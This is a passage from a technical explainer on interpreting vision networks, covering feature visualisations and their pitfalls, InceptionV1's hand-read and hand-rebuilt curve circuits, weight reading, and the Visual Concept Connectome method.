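Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong option. They took SAE features from the final layers of six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps marking the relevant regions. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3 models of similar size. DINOv2 and SigLIP, another model trained on images and text, scored about 71. So people learn something from the pictures, but because participants saw all the kinds together, the results don't show how much each kind helped.

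In the other task, participants described the feature in writing and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least with one another. Labels that people feel sure about may therefore be no better than others.

Models whose features were active in small regions tended to have more interpretable features, but this comparison has only six data points, and the 2023 study found no reliable relation of a similar kind among single units. If the relation did hold within each model, edge and texture features should be relatively interpretable, since many of them are active in only a few patches. The new tasks covered only final-layer features, so there is little direct evidence on how well people interpret pictures of early SAE features.

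### Do visualisations and photographs take the same path?

A picture could excite a unit strongly and still mislead if it does so in a different way from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in InceptionV1. They visualised units in its last layer, each standing for one class, and fed the pictures back through the network. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should excite many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

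At each layer, the researchers computed the rank correlation *s* between the activations for pairs of images and placed it on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{photo, visualisation}} - s_{\text{different classes}}}{s_{\text{same class}} - s_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The score is 1 if a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of aeroplanes do. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

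Some of this mismatch is harmless, because a visualisation could have odd colours and textures and still show a cat's face correctly, as Geirhos and colleagues accept. But the middle layers should respond to object parts, and the score there was still near 0. So we can't conclude from the textures and curves in a visualisation of "cat" that the network builds its cat category from them. The test covers only last-layer units in one network, with one visualisation method, so it doesn't show that pictures of curve detectors have the same fault. Curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, which leaves less room for an unusual path through the network.

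Newer visualisation methods aim for more natural pictures. *VITAL* (2025) reports that most existing methods produce highly repetitive patterns and work poorly on transformers. A separate classifier named the correct class for only 13% of the pictures that one such method, MACO, made from ResNet-50, compared with 69% of real photographs. VITAL produces cleaner pictures but still handles complex spatial arrangements poorly, which is a drawback for explaining objects, whose parts have to be in the right places. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, extend visualisation to intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and transformers. They also use it to generate adversarial examples, so feature pictures and adversarial images remain closely related. A more natural-looking picture could still excite a unit by an unusual path, so Geirhos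 and colleagues recommend running their test on every new method.

They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that a unit's visualisation shows something unrelated to its normal function. This matters mainly for auditing models that other people have built, but it also means that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. Their mathematical results explain why.

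Suppose a unit computes a function *f* from images to numbers between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation method would give us the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values. We want to use these to predict *f*(*x*) for a new image. A guess halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left|f(x) - \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2}\right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

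Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error if all we know is that *f* is a neural network. For any *f*, there is another network with the same two extreme images and values for which the prediction is at least this far off somewhere. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *f*(*x*) = *x*¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at *x* = 0.9 the first gives 0.9 and the second almost 0. We can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong assumptions, such as that *f* is a straight line in a single input.

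These are worst-case results. A trained network may well behave more smoothly than the counterexamples, and people's above-chance scores suggest that pictures are often informative in practice. But the theorem shows that a picture can't be trusted without further evidence about the unit. Photographs from across the whole range of activations provide some of that evidence because, unlike the top nine alone, they show how the unit responds between its extremes.

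### When the active patch is not the cause

In transformers, even a photograph with a heatmap can mislead. Researchers mark the patches where an SAE feature is most active and look at what those patches contain, but attention may have carried the relevant information there from elsewhere in the image.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature, which they call "Despair", that was most active on a patch of background floor in a photograph. They traced the activation back to the input and found that it was caused by pills spilled elsewhere in the picture. The feature became active only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch would have missed the cause.

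Their method works backwards from the feature's activation through the SAE and the transformer, dividing credit for the activation among the image patches. To check the result, they started with a blank image and restored patches of the photograph one at a time, in order of either credit or activation. The feature's activation recovered faster when they used credit, with a modest gain even for features whose active patches matched their meaning. A mostly blank image is unlike the photographs the network trained on, so this is only rough evidence about causes in the full picture, though considerably better evidence than the position of the highest activation.

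The problem is much worse in late layers. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features at each layer and counted those whose most active patches did not match the patches that caused the activation. There were few before layer 9, and all of those were active only in the class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They judged this by hand, which they concede is subjective, but the trend makes sense because information can move again at each attention step. In a hierarchy, heatmaps are therefore more reliable for lines and textures than for the object features above them.

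The mistake can easily pass into automatic labels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tests a version of the usual labelling procedure that hides every patch where the feature is inactive before a language model describes the feature. In the "Despair" photograph, this could hide the pills. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) includes a prompt that also shows the labelling model reconstructions of the image with the feature turned down and up. The model can then describe what changed anywhere in the image.

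### How researchers checked the curve detectors

The best way to address these doubts is to test a neuron's label without relying on the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly. Researchers did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1's fifth layer. They focused on one neuron, which is active at about 11% of the positions where the network applies it.

The researchers first drew curves of varying orientation and radius. Some of these drawings excited the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. The drawings contained no clocks, so the neuron does not need one to respond. Next, the researchers drew angles, which contain lines in suitable directions but no curve. The neuron responded to some of them, and its response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. Colour and brightness had little effect on its response. When the researchers rotated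 photographs and plotted each detector's response against the angle, they got a bell-shaped tuning curve.

To find out what the neuron does on ordinary images, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing their activations. The four groups were curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The groups separated cleanly by activation. The crops came from the whole range of activations, including images that inhibit the neuron, so they provide evidence that the top nine photographs can't.

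The result is less clear-cut when activations are weighted by how often they occur, because strong activations are rare and most of the neuron's activity is weak. With this weighting, the researchers found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute much of the rest to subtle curves that the person sorting the images missed, because faint curves often appear in visualisations of the earlier units that contributed to each response. That may be correct, but the evidence relies partly on the kind of picture that the sorting was supposed to check. The synthetic curves also showed that tiny changes in orientation or radius can shift the response by several standard deviations. So "curve detector" is a good description of the neuron, but we can't use it to predict every response.

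This work took months, although the researchers had expected it to take a week. Surveys of thousands of features have to check each one less thoroughly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* classes a feature as a "line" feature if its pictures show a straight or curved structure within a patch, and acknowledges that different researchers may interpret the same feature differently.

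The tests were also possible because a curve is simple. Orientation and radius describe most of what matters about it, and a short program can draw every combination of the two while keeping colour and background fixed. The neuron's receptive field is small, so few other things can affect it. Researchers can also trace its inputs back to the pixels through only a few layers, and the weights provide further evidence.

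A dog's head cannot be drawn in a comparable way, because breed, pose, lighting and expression all vary, and nobody knows which of these affect the unit's response. A crude drawing might fail to activate a real dog-head detector, while a realistic image from a generative model could include fur, grass or a collar along with the head. Cutting heads out of photographs and pasting them elsewhere adds edges that were not in the original photographs.

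The difficulty begins in the layer just above the curve detectors, where one unit looks like an upward-facing curve detector but also responds to synthetic curves at two other angles, for no obvious reason. Photographs suggest an explanation, because the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers therefore think of it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. To test that label as thoroughly as they tested "curve", they would have to vary the rim's shape and tilt, the camera's position and the object the rim belongs to.

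## How does a network build a curve or a car from edges?

The weights leading into a unit show how the network computes its activation, so they give a check on the unit's label that is separate from the pictures and photographs that excite it. If a supposed curve detector took its largest inputs from colour units, in no particular spatial arrangement, we would doubt the label whatever the pictures looked like. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI read the weights of InceptionV1 by hand to find out how it builds curves, dog heads and cars. The curve detectors in the fifth layer are probably the strongest case of explaining a feature by building up from edges, because the researchers also rebuilt them from scratch.

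### How to read a convolution weight

A first-layer weight multiplies a pixel value, but a weight in a later layer multiplies the output of an earlier unit, so it means little until we know what that unit detects. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) therefore divides the work into two steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them, and a mistake in the first step carries over into the second.

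Between an earlier unit *i* and a later unit *j* there is a grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position. The later unit's activation at position *p* is

$$a_j(p) = \max\left(0,\ b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\Delta} W_{ij}(\Delta)\, a_i(p+\Delta)\right)$$

where Δ is an offset from *p*, such as "two steps left and one up", and $b_j$ is a constant. If the weight at that offset is positive, unit *i* excites unit *j* whenever it is active two steps left and one up. If the weight is negative, it inhibits unit *j*. The grid is therefore a map of where the earlier feature counts for the later one and where it counts against it.

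Inhibition is harder to interpret than excitation because the network sets negative totals to zero. Totals of −5 and −500 give the same output, so *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) questions how useful it is to know that an image produces a very negative total. A negative weight affects the output only when something else excites the unit. The paper also notes that the images that most inhibit a unit often look unrelated to those that excite it, especially in later layers. Curve detectors are easier to interpret because the images that most inhibit them contain curves at the wrong orientation.

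Each fifth-layer curve detector has a 5 by 5 grid of weights for each of the fourth layer's 256 units, or 6,400 incoming weights in total. InceptionV1 stores these as two sets of weights. The first reduces the fourth layer's outputs to a smaller number of channels, and the second applies a 5 by 5 filter to those channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets together and interpret the product. This ignores one step where the network sets negative values to zero.

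Nobody reads all 6,400 weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) generally look at the largest ones, and say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the many small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the weights have size 1 and the other 6,300 have size 0.02. The absolute values of the small weights would add up to 126, compared with 100 for the large ones. The small weights would matter little if their effects mostly cancelled, but we can't find out whether they do by looking only at the largest weights.

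### From edges and colour contrasts to lines

First-layer units that respond to lines inhibit second-layer edge detectors whose preferred edges are at right angles to those lines. The third layer builds line detectors from 3 by 3 neighbourhoods of these edge detectors.

A line detector has to distinguish a single line from a texture of parallel stripes. According to *Curve Detectors*, line and curve detectors seem to do this through weak inhibition from parallel lines on either side. For example, a vertical line detector might have a 3×3 grid of weights from the same vertical edge detector, with +1 in the middle column and −0.5 in the outer two. A single line down the middle gives a total of 3, while stripes that activate the edge detector at all nine positions give 3 − 3 = 0.

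Line detectors also receive input from colour contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that these units, whatever their hues, excite a line detector when the two colours lie on either side of the line and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line. The line detector therefore keeps information about orientation but discards hue, so it can respond to a boundary between red and green much as it does to one between blue and yellow. Describing it as a detector of light and dark would leave out these colour inputs.

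### From lines to curves

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in its third through sixth layers. Some in the third layer respond most strongly to several concentric curves, and others to a line with short lines sticking out of it at right angles. The detectors in the third and fourth layers also respond, more weakly, to curves that face the opposite way. The researchers call these weaker responses echoes. The ten detectors in the fifth layer have no echoes and respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

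These ten curve detectors get most of their input from the fourth layer's simpler curve detectors and from line detectors. When an early curve detector and a later one have the same orientation, the grid of weights between them has a band of strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. Olah and colleagues read this as a check for a small tangent curve at each point along the large one. If the early detector faces the opposite way, the weights along the curve are negative. If its orientation is slightly different, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better.

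Inhibition from opposed curves could explain why the echoes, early detectors' weak responses to reversed curves, disappear in later units. Suppose an early detector outputs 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the reverse. A later unit that adds the aligned detector's output and subtracts the opposed detector's output gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the aligned curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the reversed one. The network sets the negative result to zero.

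Curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the researchers call combing. Combing could help the network detect wheel spokes, clock markings or fur, or it could be a side effect of how the network implements inhibition. The researchers don't clearly favour either explanation.

### A worked example

This invented example is much simpler than the real circuit. Three line detectors sit at the left, middle and right of a small window. They respond most strongly to lines at −30, 0 and +30 degrees (positive angles rise to the right), so together they match a shallow bowl. Each detector outputs 1 for a line at its best angle, 0.5 for a line 30 degrees off and 0 for a line 60 degrees off. The curve unit adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero.

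| Drawing | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Straight horizontal line | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversed curve (arch) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum detects a curve, even though no single input does, because each line detector has its own position. The unit also tolerates some variation in the curve's shape. If the line detectors' responses fall off evenly with angle, a flatter bowl with slopes of −15, 0 and +15 degrees gives a sum of 2.5 and an output of 0.5.

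But this unit works only at one level of contrast. If all the responses double, the straight line's sum rises to 4 and its output to 2, which is more than the bowl produced before. Inhibition from opposed orientations reduces the problem. Suppose the unit also takes input from a detector for +30 degrees on the left and one for −30 degrees on the right, both with a weight of −1. The straight line excites these as much as it excites the original outer pair, so the four cancel and the sum is only 1. At double contrast the sum is 2 and the output is still zero, while the bowl's output is 4.

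### One pattern at every rotation

The ten curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, and their weights rotate too. Olah and colleagues show this for four detectors that are 90 degrees apart. To get from one detector's grids to the next one's, we turn each grid by 90 degrees and replace each early curve detector with the one that is 90 degrees further round. If *T* stands for this rotation,

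$$W_{a \to b} \approx W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

This property is called equivariance. A convolutional network has it automatically for shifts in position, since it applies the same filter everywhere. Nothing in InceptionV1 enforces it for rotation, so the network had to learn the weights for each orientation separately. The researchers are therefore much less likely to have mistaken noise for a real pattern, because noise wouldn't repeat the same pattern at the right angle for each detector. But they chose these four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so the pattern is probably less tidy in the others.

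Much the same arrangement appears at different sizes. Small curve detectors placed around a centre feed a small circle detector in the fourth layer, and large curve detectors feed a large circle detector in the sixth. If the curves face away from the centre, their detectors feed a separate kind of unit that the researchers call an evolute detector.

To test whether these families are natural ones for a vision network, Olah and colleagues trained a new network in which half the units had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. They did not try to tune it and it classified images very badly, but it still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and parting fur. The design guaranteed rotated families but not what they would detect, so the test could have found no such counterparts.

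*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for such patterns. It proves that if a network's overall function respects a symmetry, then some choice of weights computes the same function and respects the symmetry in every layer. The proof assumes that the parameters are identifiable, which means roughly that the function determines the weights up to harmless changes such as reordering the units. It doesn't directly cover rotation in InceptionV1, since a classifier trained mostly on upright photographs can't be expected to respond in exactly the same way to upright and upside-down dogs. Mirrored dogs do look ordinary, however, and flipped pairs of units are common in the middle layers, where rotated sets become rarer.

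### Writing the weights by hand

A person reading an algorithm off a network's weights can find a plausible story in the large weights and ignore the rest. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of how edges become lines and lines become curves by building a network from it. Instead of training the network, they wrote a small Python program to set its weights. Olah says the result had hundreds of neurons over five layers, and compares it to a clean-room reimplementation, in which programmers rewrite software without copying its code.

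Olah and colleagues then showed both networks synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written detectors responded approximately as the learned ones did across that range. The researchers say that the hand-written weights "significantly mimic" the originals, which is a judgement of how similar the responses are rather than an accuracy score.

The hand-coded detectors don't match everything the learned ones do. The learned detectors prefer different colours on the two sides of a curve, for instance, and *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the question of whether hand-coded detectors could include colour. Tests on drawn curves also don't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the hand-coded detectors replaced the learned ones. Photographs would be a harder test because much of a curve detector's activity on them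 is weak and comes from images without an obvious curve.

The copy is still much better evidence than a diagram of large weights. If the researchers had misunderstood where the inputs need to be, or had left out an essential one, it would probably have failed to pick out curves at the right orientations. The copy also shows that the thousands of small weights they couldn't explain aren't needed for the main response to drawn curves.

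The test can't show that the learned network uses the same method. The worked example above has two versions, one with inhibition and one without, and at normal contrast they give identical outputs for all three drawings, so comparing only those outputs wouldn't reveal which version the network had learned. For the real curve detectors, the learned weights help to settle this, since they contain the inhibition that the account describes. Reading the weights and rebuilding the detectors therefore give much stronger evidence together than either would alone.

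### Dog heads and cars

The dog-head circuit spans four layers and starts from parts such as snouts, eyes and fur. Its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads run through three of these layers and inhibit each other at each step before they merge. The network could have used a much cruder method, responding to eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this circuit instead.

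The grids show that units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. In the last step, the positive weights extend from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in the opposite direction for right-facing heads, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

Mutual inhibition has a side effect. If *L* and *R* are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, a simplified version of the circuit computes

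$$\max(0,\ L-R) + \max(0,\ R-L) = |L-R|$$

The result is 1 if only one kind of evidence is present and 0 if both are equally strong. This is close to logical XOR, "one or the other but not both", and Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. The real circuit also has more direct paths from parts to later head detectors, which bypass the left and right pathways, so the two cancel less completely than in the formula.

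Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify right-facing animals, which supports part of this account. To conclude that the detector handles only that direction, we would also need to know that the network still classifies left-facing animals correctly.

The car detector, in the eighth layer, responds to windows above wheels and takes its window and wheel inputs from the layer before. To display this arrangement, Voss and colleagues generated an image for each position in the grid, matching the combined weights from all the input units at that position. The images broadly showed windows above wheels. The method works less well when one position has large weights from several unrelated features, since a single image can't show them all.

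These weights show where each part counts, but not whether the network needs both windows and wheels to detect a car. The circuit also covers only the step from wheel and window detectors to a car detector, so explaining the car from edges would still require showing how the network builds a wheel. Circle detectors are a plausible ingredient, but finding that curves form circles in one part of the network and wheels form cars in another doesn't establish a chain of links between them.

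*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes this body of work as giving strong visual intuition for how simple features combine into complex ones. That seems a fair description of the car and dog-head circuits. The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger because it includes a hand-written copy of them.

### Where reading by hand becomes difficult

In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Understanding a neuron in this sense is a much lower standard than rebuilding it. Rebuilding one family of detectors took hundreds of artificial neurons, and the circuits are shallow enough to check easily.

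Polysemantic neurons, such as the dog neurons in the ninth layer that also carry the car signal, are a serious obstacle to reading the weights in higher layers. Suppose four neurons each respond with 1 to a different breed of dog, and a car makes all four respond with 0.5. A later unit adds the four responses and subtracts 1. It gives 1 − 1 = 0 for a terrier and 2 − 1 = 1 for a car, so it is a good car detector. But its weight from the terrier neuron is positive, and someone who had labelled that neuron "terrier" would conclude that terriers count as evidence for cars.

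Early vision has this problem too, because a circuit drawn with one node per neuron leaves out the extra curve features that Gorton found.

Linking features that are several layers apart is another difficulty. Researchers often multiply the weights of all the layers between them, ignoring the step that sets negative values to zero. Voss and colleagues call the result expanded weights. These can reveal a simple pattern. For example, one fifth-layer unit gets its strongest inputs from five units that distinguish colour from black and white. Its expanded weights from the third layer show that together these five units detect an absence of colour in the centre.

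They can also hide a strong link completely. Boundary detectors in the fifth layer respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Their inputs include one unit for fine detail on the left and another for fine detail on the right. If *F* is the amount of fine detail on each side, these two inputs contribute roughly

$$\max(0,\ F_{\text{left}}-F_{\text{right}}) + \max(0,\ F_{\text{right}}-F_{\text{left}})$$

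This sum is large when gravel is on the left and sky is on the right. Without the two maximum operations, the terms cancel and the sum is always zero. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in the real network, where the expanded weights wrongly suggest that fine detail has no effect on a boundary detector. The dog-head formula has the same structure, so the same method would miss that link too. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes the result of removing these operations as a poor approximation of the model's behaviour, but a reasonable guide to what would happen downstream if the intermediate units were active.

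One remedy is to measure the influence of a feature on a particular image, where we know which units are active. This gives up the main attraction of reading weights, which is that the result doesn't depend on a choice of images. Another is to change the network. *Bilinear Decomposition* explains that when a layer sets negative values to zero, no simple formula describes how its input features interact without considering the inputs. It proposes bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input:

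$$y_k = \left(\sum_i W_{ki}x_i\right)\left(\sum_j V_{kj}x_j\right) = \sum_{i,j} W_{ki}V_{kj}\,x_i x_j$$

Each output is then a weighted sum over pairs of features, and the weights for every pair are available without running the network. But this helps only with networks built this way, and InceptionV1 isn't one of them.

Vision transformers add a further problem. In a convolution, the weight from a wheel detector two steps below the centre is the same for every photograph. In an attention step, the contribution of feature *i* at patch *q* to feature *j* at patch *p* is roughly

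$$\alpha_{pq}(x)\, W_{ij}\, a_i(q)$$

where $W_{ij}$ is fixed but $\alpha_{pq}(x)$, the share of attention that patch *p* gives to patch *q*, depends on the whole image *x*. If that share is 0.8 in one photograph and 0.05 in another, the same wheel contributes 16 times as much in the first. *Image Model Interpretability* lists as an open problem which of the techniques for reading image circuits carry over to vision transformers. Someone who reads a transformer's weights can work out what an attention step would copy from a patch with a wheel in it, but has to run the model on a photograph to find out how much it copies.

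## How are links between concepts in different layers found automatically?

Researchers needed months to explain one family of curve detectors by hand, and reading weights works best when each neuron has a single meaning. Automatic methods try to avoid both problems. Most look for concepts as directions in each layer's activations, then run the network on images to work out how a change in an earlier layer would affect a later one, and score links by the result. One such method, the Visual Concept Connectome, draws graphs that run from colours and oriented patterns up to "tow truck", without anyone listing the concepts in advance. The evidence for its links is weaker than it looks from the graphs, and part of the hierarchy comes from the way the method cuts up images.

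### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

The Visual Concept Connectome adapts Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a technique that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced for measuring whether a concept matters to a class. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts TCAV with heatmaps that score each pixel. If a network labels a photograph "doctor", a heatmap can mark the important pixels, but TCAV can test whether the concept "woman" affected the prediction.

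Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class. We collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, run them all through the network and record their activations in one layer. We then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the stripes. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's training labels, because the examples alone define it. But if all the pictures of stripes show shirts, the vector may partly represent cloth.

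With $v_C$ for the CAV, $h(x)$ for the layer's activations on image *x*, and $g_k$ for the function that computes the score of class *k* from those activations, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k$ gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. *S* is therefore the rate at which the class score rises as we move the activations towards the concept. If *S* is 2, a step of 0.01 raises the "zebra" score by about 0.02. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which *S* is positive:

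$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If 45 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. A vector trained on random pictures also produces a score, so researchers use a t-test to check whether the concept's score differs from the scores of random sets. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones, which keeps information about their size.

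TCAV can't build a hierarchy by itself, because someone has to choose the concepts and it links each one directly to the class, not to concepts in other layers.

### CRAFT and Concept Relevance Propagation

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, finds concepts without anyone supplying examples. It breaks a late layer's activations down into a small set of recurring patterns, which it treats as concepts. For each concept, it takes the images that activate it most strongly and searches an earlier layer for sub-concepts in them. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) point out in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* that CRAFT cannot measure how much a sub-concept contributes to the concept above it. CRAFT could find a wheel sub-concept in pictures of trucks even if wheels contributed nothing to the network's truck concept.

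Concept Relevance Propagation, from Achtibat and colleagues in the same year, does measure influence between layers. It starts with a class score and passes credit for it backwards, giving each unit a share based on how much it contributed. Following only the credit that passes through one neuron shows which earlier neurons and pixels contributed to that neuron's part in the decision. Kowal and colleagues object that such methods explain single images instead of whole classes and ignore superposition.

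### How the Visual Concept Connectome finds concepts

The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) takes its name from the map of connections in a brain. It needs a trained network, a choice of layers and about 50 images of one class.

VCC first cuts each image into segments. Each layer has one activation vector for each position in the image, and VCC starts at the highest chosen layer by grouping positions with similar vectors. It then moves down a layer and repeats the grouping within each segment. For example, a segment that contains a truck might split into a cab and wheels, and a wheel might later split into a tyre and a hub. VCC chooses the number of pieces using the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters separate.

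In ResNet-50, VCC's average segment covered 4.2% of the image in the lowest of four layers and 47.9% in the highest. Segments from ACE, an earlier method that cuts images up by colour, covered about 2% in every layer studied. Kowal and colleagues count the growth in VCC's favour because receptive fields also grow with depth. But the top-down procedure guarantees much of this growth, since a piece of a segment can't be larger than the segment. In a vision transformer, VCC's segments grew from 10.0% to 54.1% of the image, although units in all four layers could draw on the entire image.

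The second step groups the segments into concepts. For each segment, VCC blanks out the rest of the image, runs it through the network again and averages the layer's activations over all positions. It sorts the averaged vectors from all the images into 25 clusters using k-means. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the mean of its members. VCC discards the small clusters, and each remaining centre is a concept. People can see what a concept stands for by looking at the segments in its cluster.

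Blanking out a wheel's surroundings stops them from influencing its vector, but it also creates an outline that was not in the photograph. This is a drawback in early layers, where many units detect edges and would respond to the outline as well as to the wheel.

### How it scores a link

To score a link, VCC first trains a CAV for the earlier concept, using that concept's segments as the positive examples. It then works out whether a small step along this vector would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept. With $v_a$ for the earlier concept's CAV, $q_b$ for the later concept's centre, $h_a(x)$ for the earlier layer's activations and *f* for the part of the network between the two layers,

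$$S_{a \to b}(x) = -\nabla\, \|f(h_a(x)) - q_b\| \cdot v_a$$

The published formula for *S* has no minus sign, but it needs one to match the accompanying text, in which a positive value means a move towards the later concept. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's segments for which *S* is positive. The pseudocode in the supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* instead counts values above 1, a discrepancy that anyone reproducing the method would also have to resolve.

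VCC repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keeps only links whose scores differ significantly from 0.5. It uses ordinary TCAV to score links from the highest layer to the class. Building a graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, and building one of every layer takes about 36 hours.

Kowal and colleagues draw higher-scoring links as darker lines, and describe darker lines as larger contributions. But the score is only the fraction of segments in which a step towards the earlier concept brings the later layer closer to the later concept, however small the change. If a step towards "wheel" brings the later layer closer to "truck" in 40 of 50 segments, the link scores 0.8. If it brings the layer closer by a tiny amount in all 50, the link scores 1.0. If the step reduces the distance by 0.1 in 40 segments and increases it by 2 in the other ten, the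 link still scores 0.8, although on average the step increases the distance by 0.32. Averaging the sensitivities, as in the variant of TCAV above, would reveal that increase.

Low scores are also easy to misread. A score of 0.1 means that a step towards the earlier concept nearly always moves the later layer away from the later concept. This is consistent inhibition, but it looks like a weak link in the graph. Such links may be common in early layers. In ResNet-50, links from the lowest of the four layers had an average score of 0.414. Unless that average counts discarded links as zeros, slightly more than half of the steps towards an early concept moved the later layer away from the linked concept.

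### The tow truck

The main example is a graph of all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 for the class "tow truck". Near the bottom, a concept for oriented patterns and one for brown feed a second-layer concept for oriented green and brown patterns. "Wheels" and "asphalt" in the eighth layer feed "wheel on the road" in the ninth. At the top, one concept covers tow trucks and another covers the surroundings, including roads, trees, people and the car being towed. Both have strong links to the class.

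An explanation that builds up from edges and textures needs a graph like this, which includes low-level concepts and attaches a number to each link. The graph also strongly links the tow truck's surroundings to the class, and a list of truck parts would not include those surroundings.

VCC finds the eighth layer's segments by cutting up those of the ninth, so a segment showing a wheel on a road was always likely to split into a wheel and some asphalt. We therefore can't treat this nesting as a discovery about the network. The link score is calculated separately and could have been low, so it provides some evidence that the network combines the wheel and the asphalt.

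The method can also make early concepts look more advanced than they are. Kowal and colleagues describe a graph for the class "jay" in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, and find colours and "bird parts" in the network's third convolutional layer. According to the catalogue of InceptionV1's early units, that layer detects lines, tiny curves, colours and textures. All the images in the jay graph show jays, and the segments come from larger segments that show birds. A cluster of similar textures could therefore consist mostly of wing patches, which a person would naturally call a bird part. The same cluster might have included roof tiles if the researchers had used pictures of many classes.

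### Do the concepts and links matter to the network?

Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing them. For 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they picked one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted it from the activations *z*:

$$z' = z - \varepsilon\, \frac{q}{\|q\|}$$

Here *q* is the concept's centre and ε sets the strength of the suppression. As ε increased, subtracting the concept reduced accuracy on the class faster than subtracting random directions did, in every network tested. For MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 with concepts and 0.32 with random directions, where a lower number means more damage.

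Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. In ResNet-50 and VGG16, the activations at these layers are never negative, so the centre of almost any cluster points in broadly the same direction as the layer's average activation. Subtracting that centre weakens much of what the layer represents. A random direction in hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most of what the layer represents, so subtracting it has little effect. A fairer test would compare a tow-truck concept with concepts from unrelated classes. The result shows that the centres lie in directions the network uses, but not that each one stands for something specific.

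The test of the links is a correlation. For each concept, the researchers took every path of links from the concept up to the class and averaged the link scores, first along each path and then over the *P* paths:

$$\text{APS}(q) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} e(l,p)$$

*L* is the number of links in a path and $e(l,p)$ is the score of the link at step *l* of path *p*. This average path strength was positively correlated with the class score that the network gives to the concept's own segments, summed over the segments, in VGG16, the vision transformer ViT-B and four other models.

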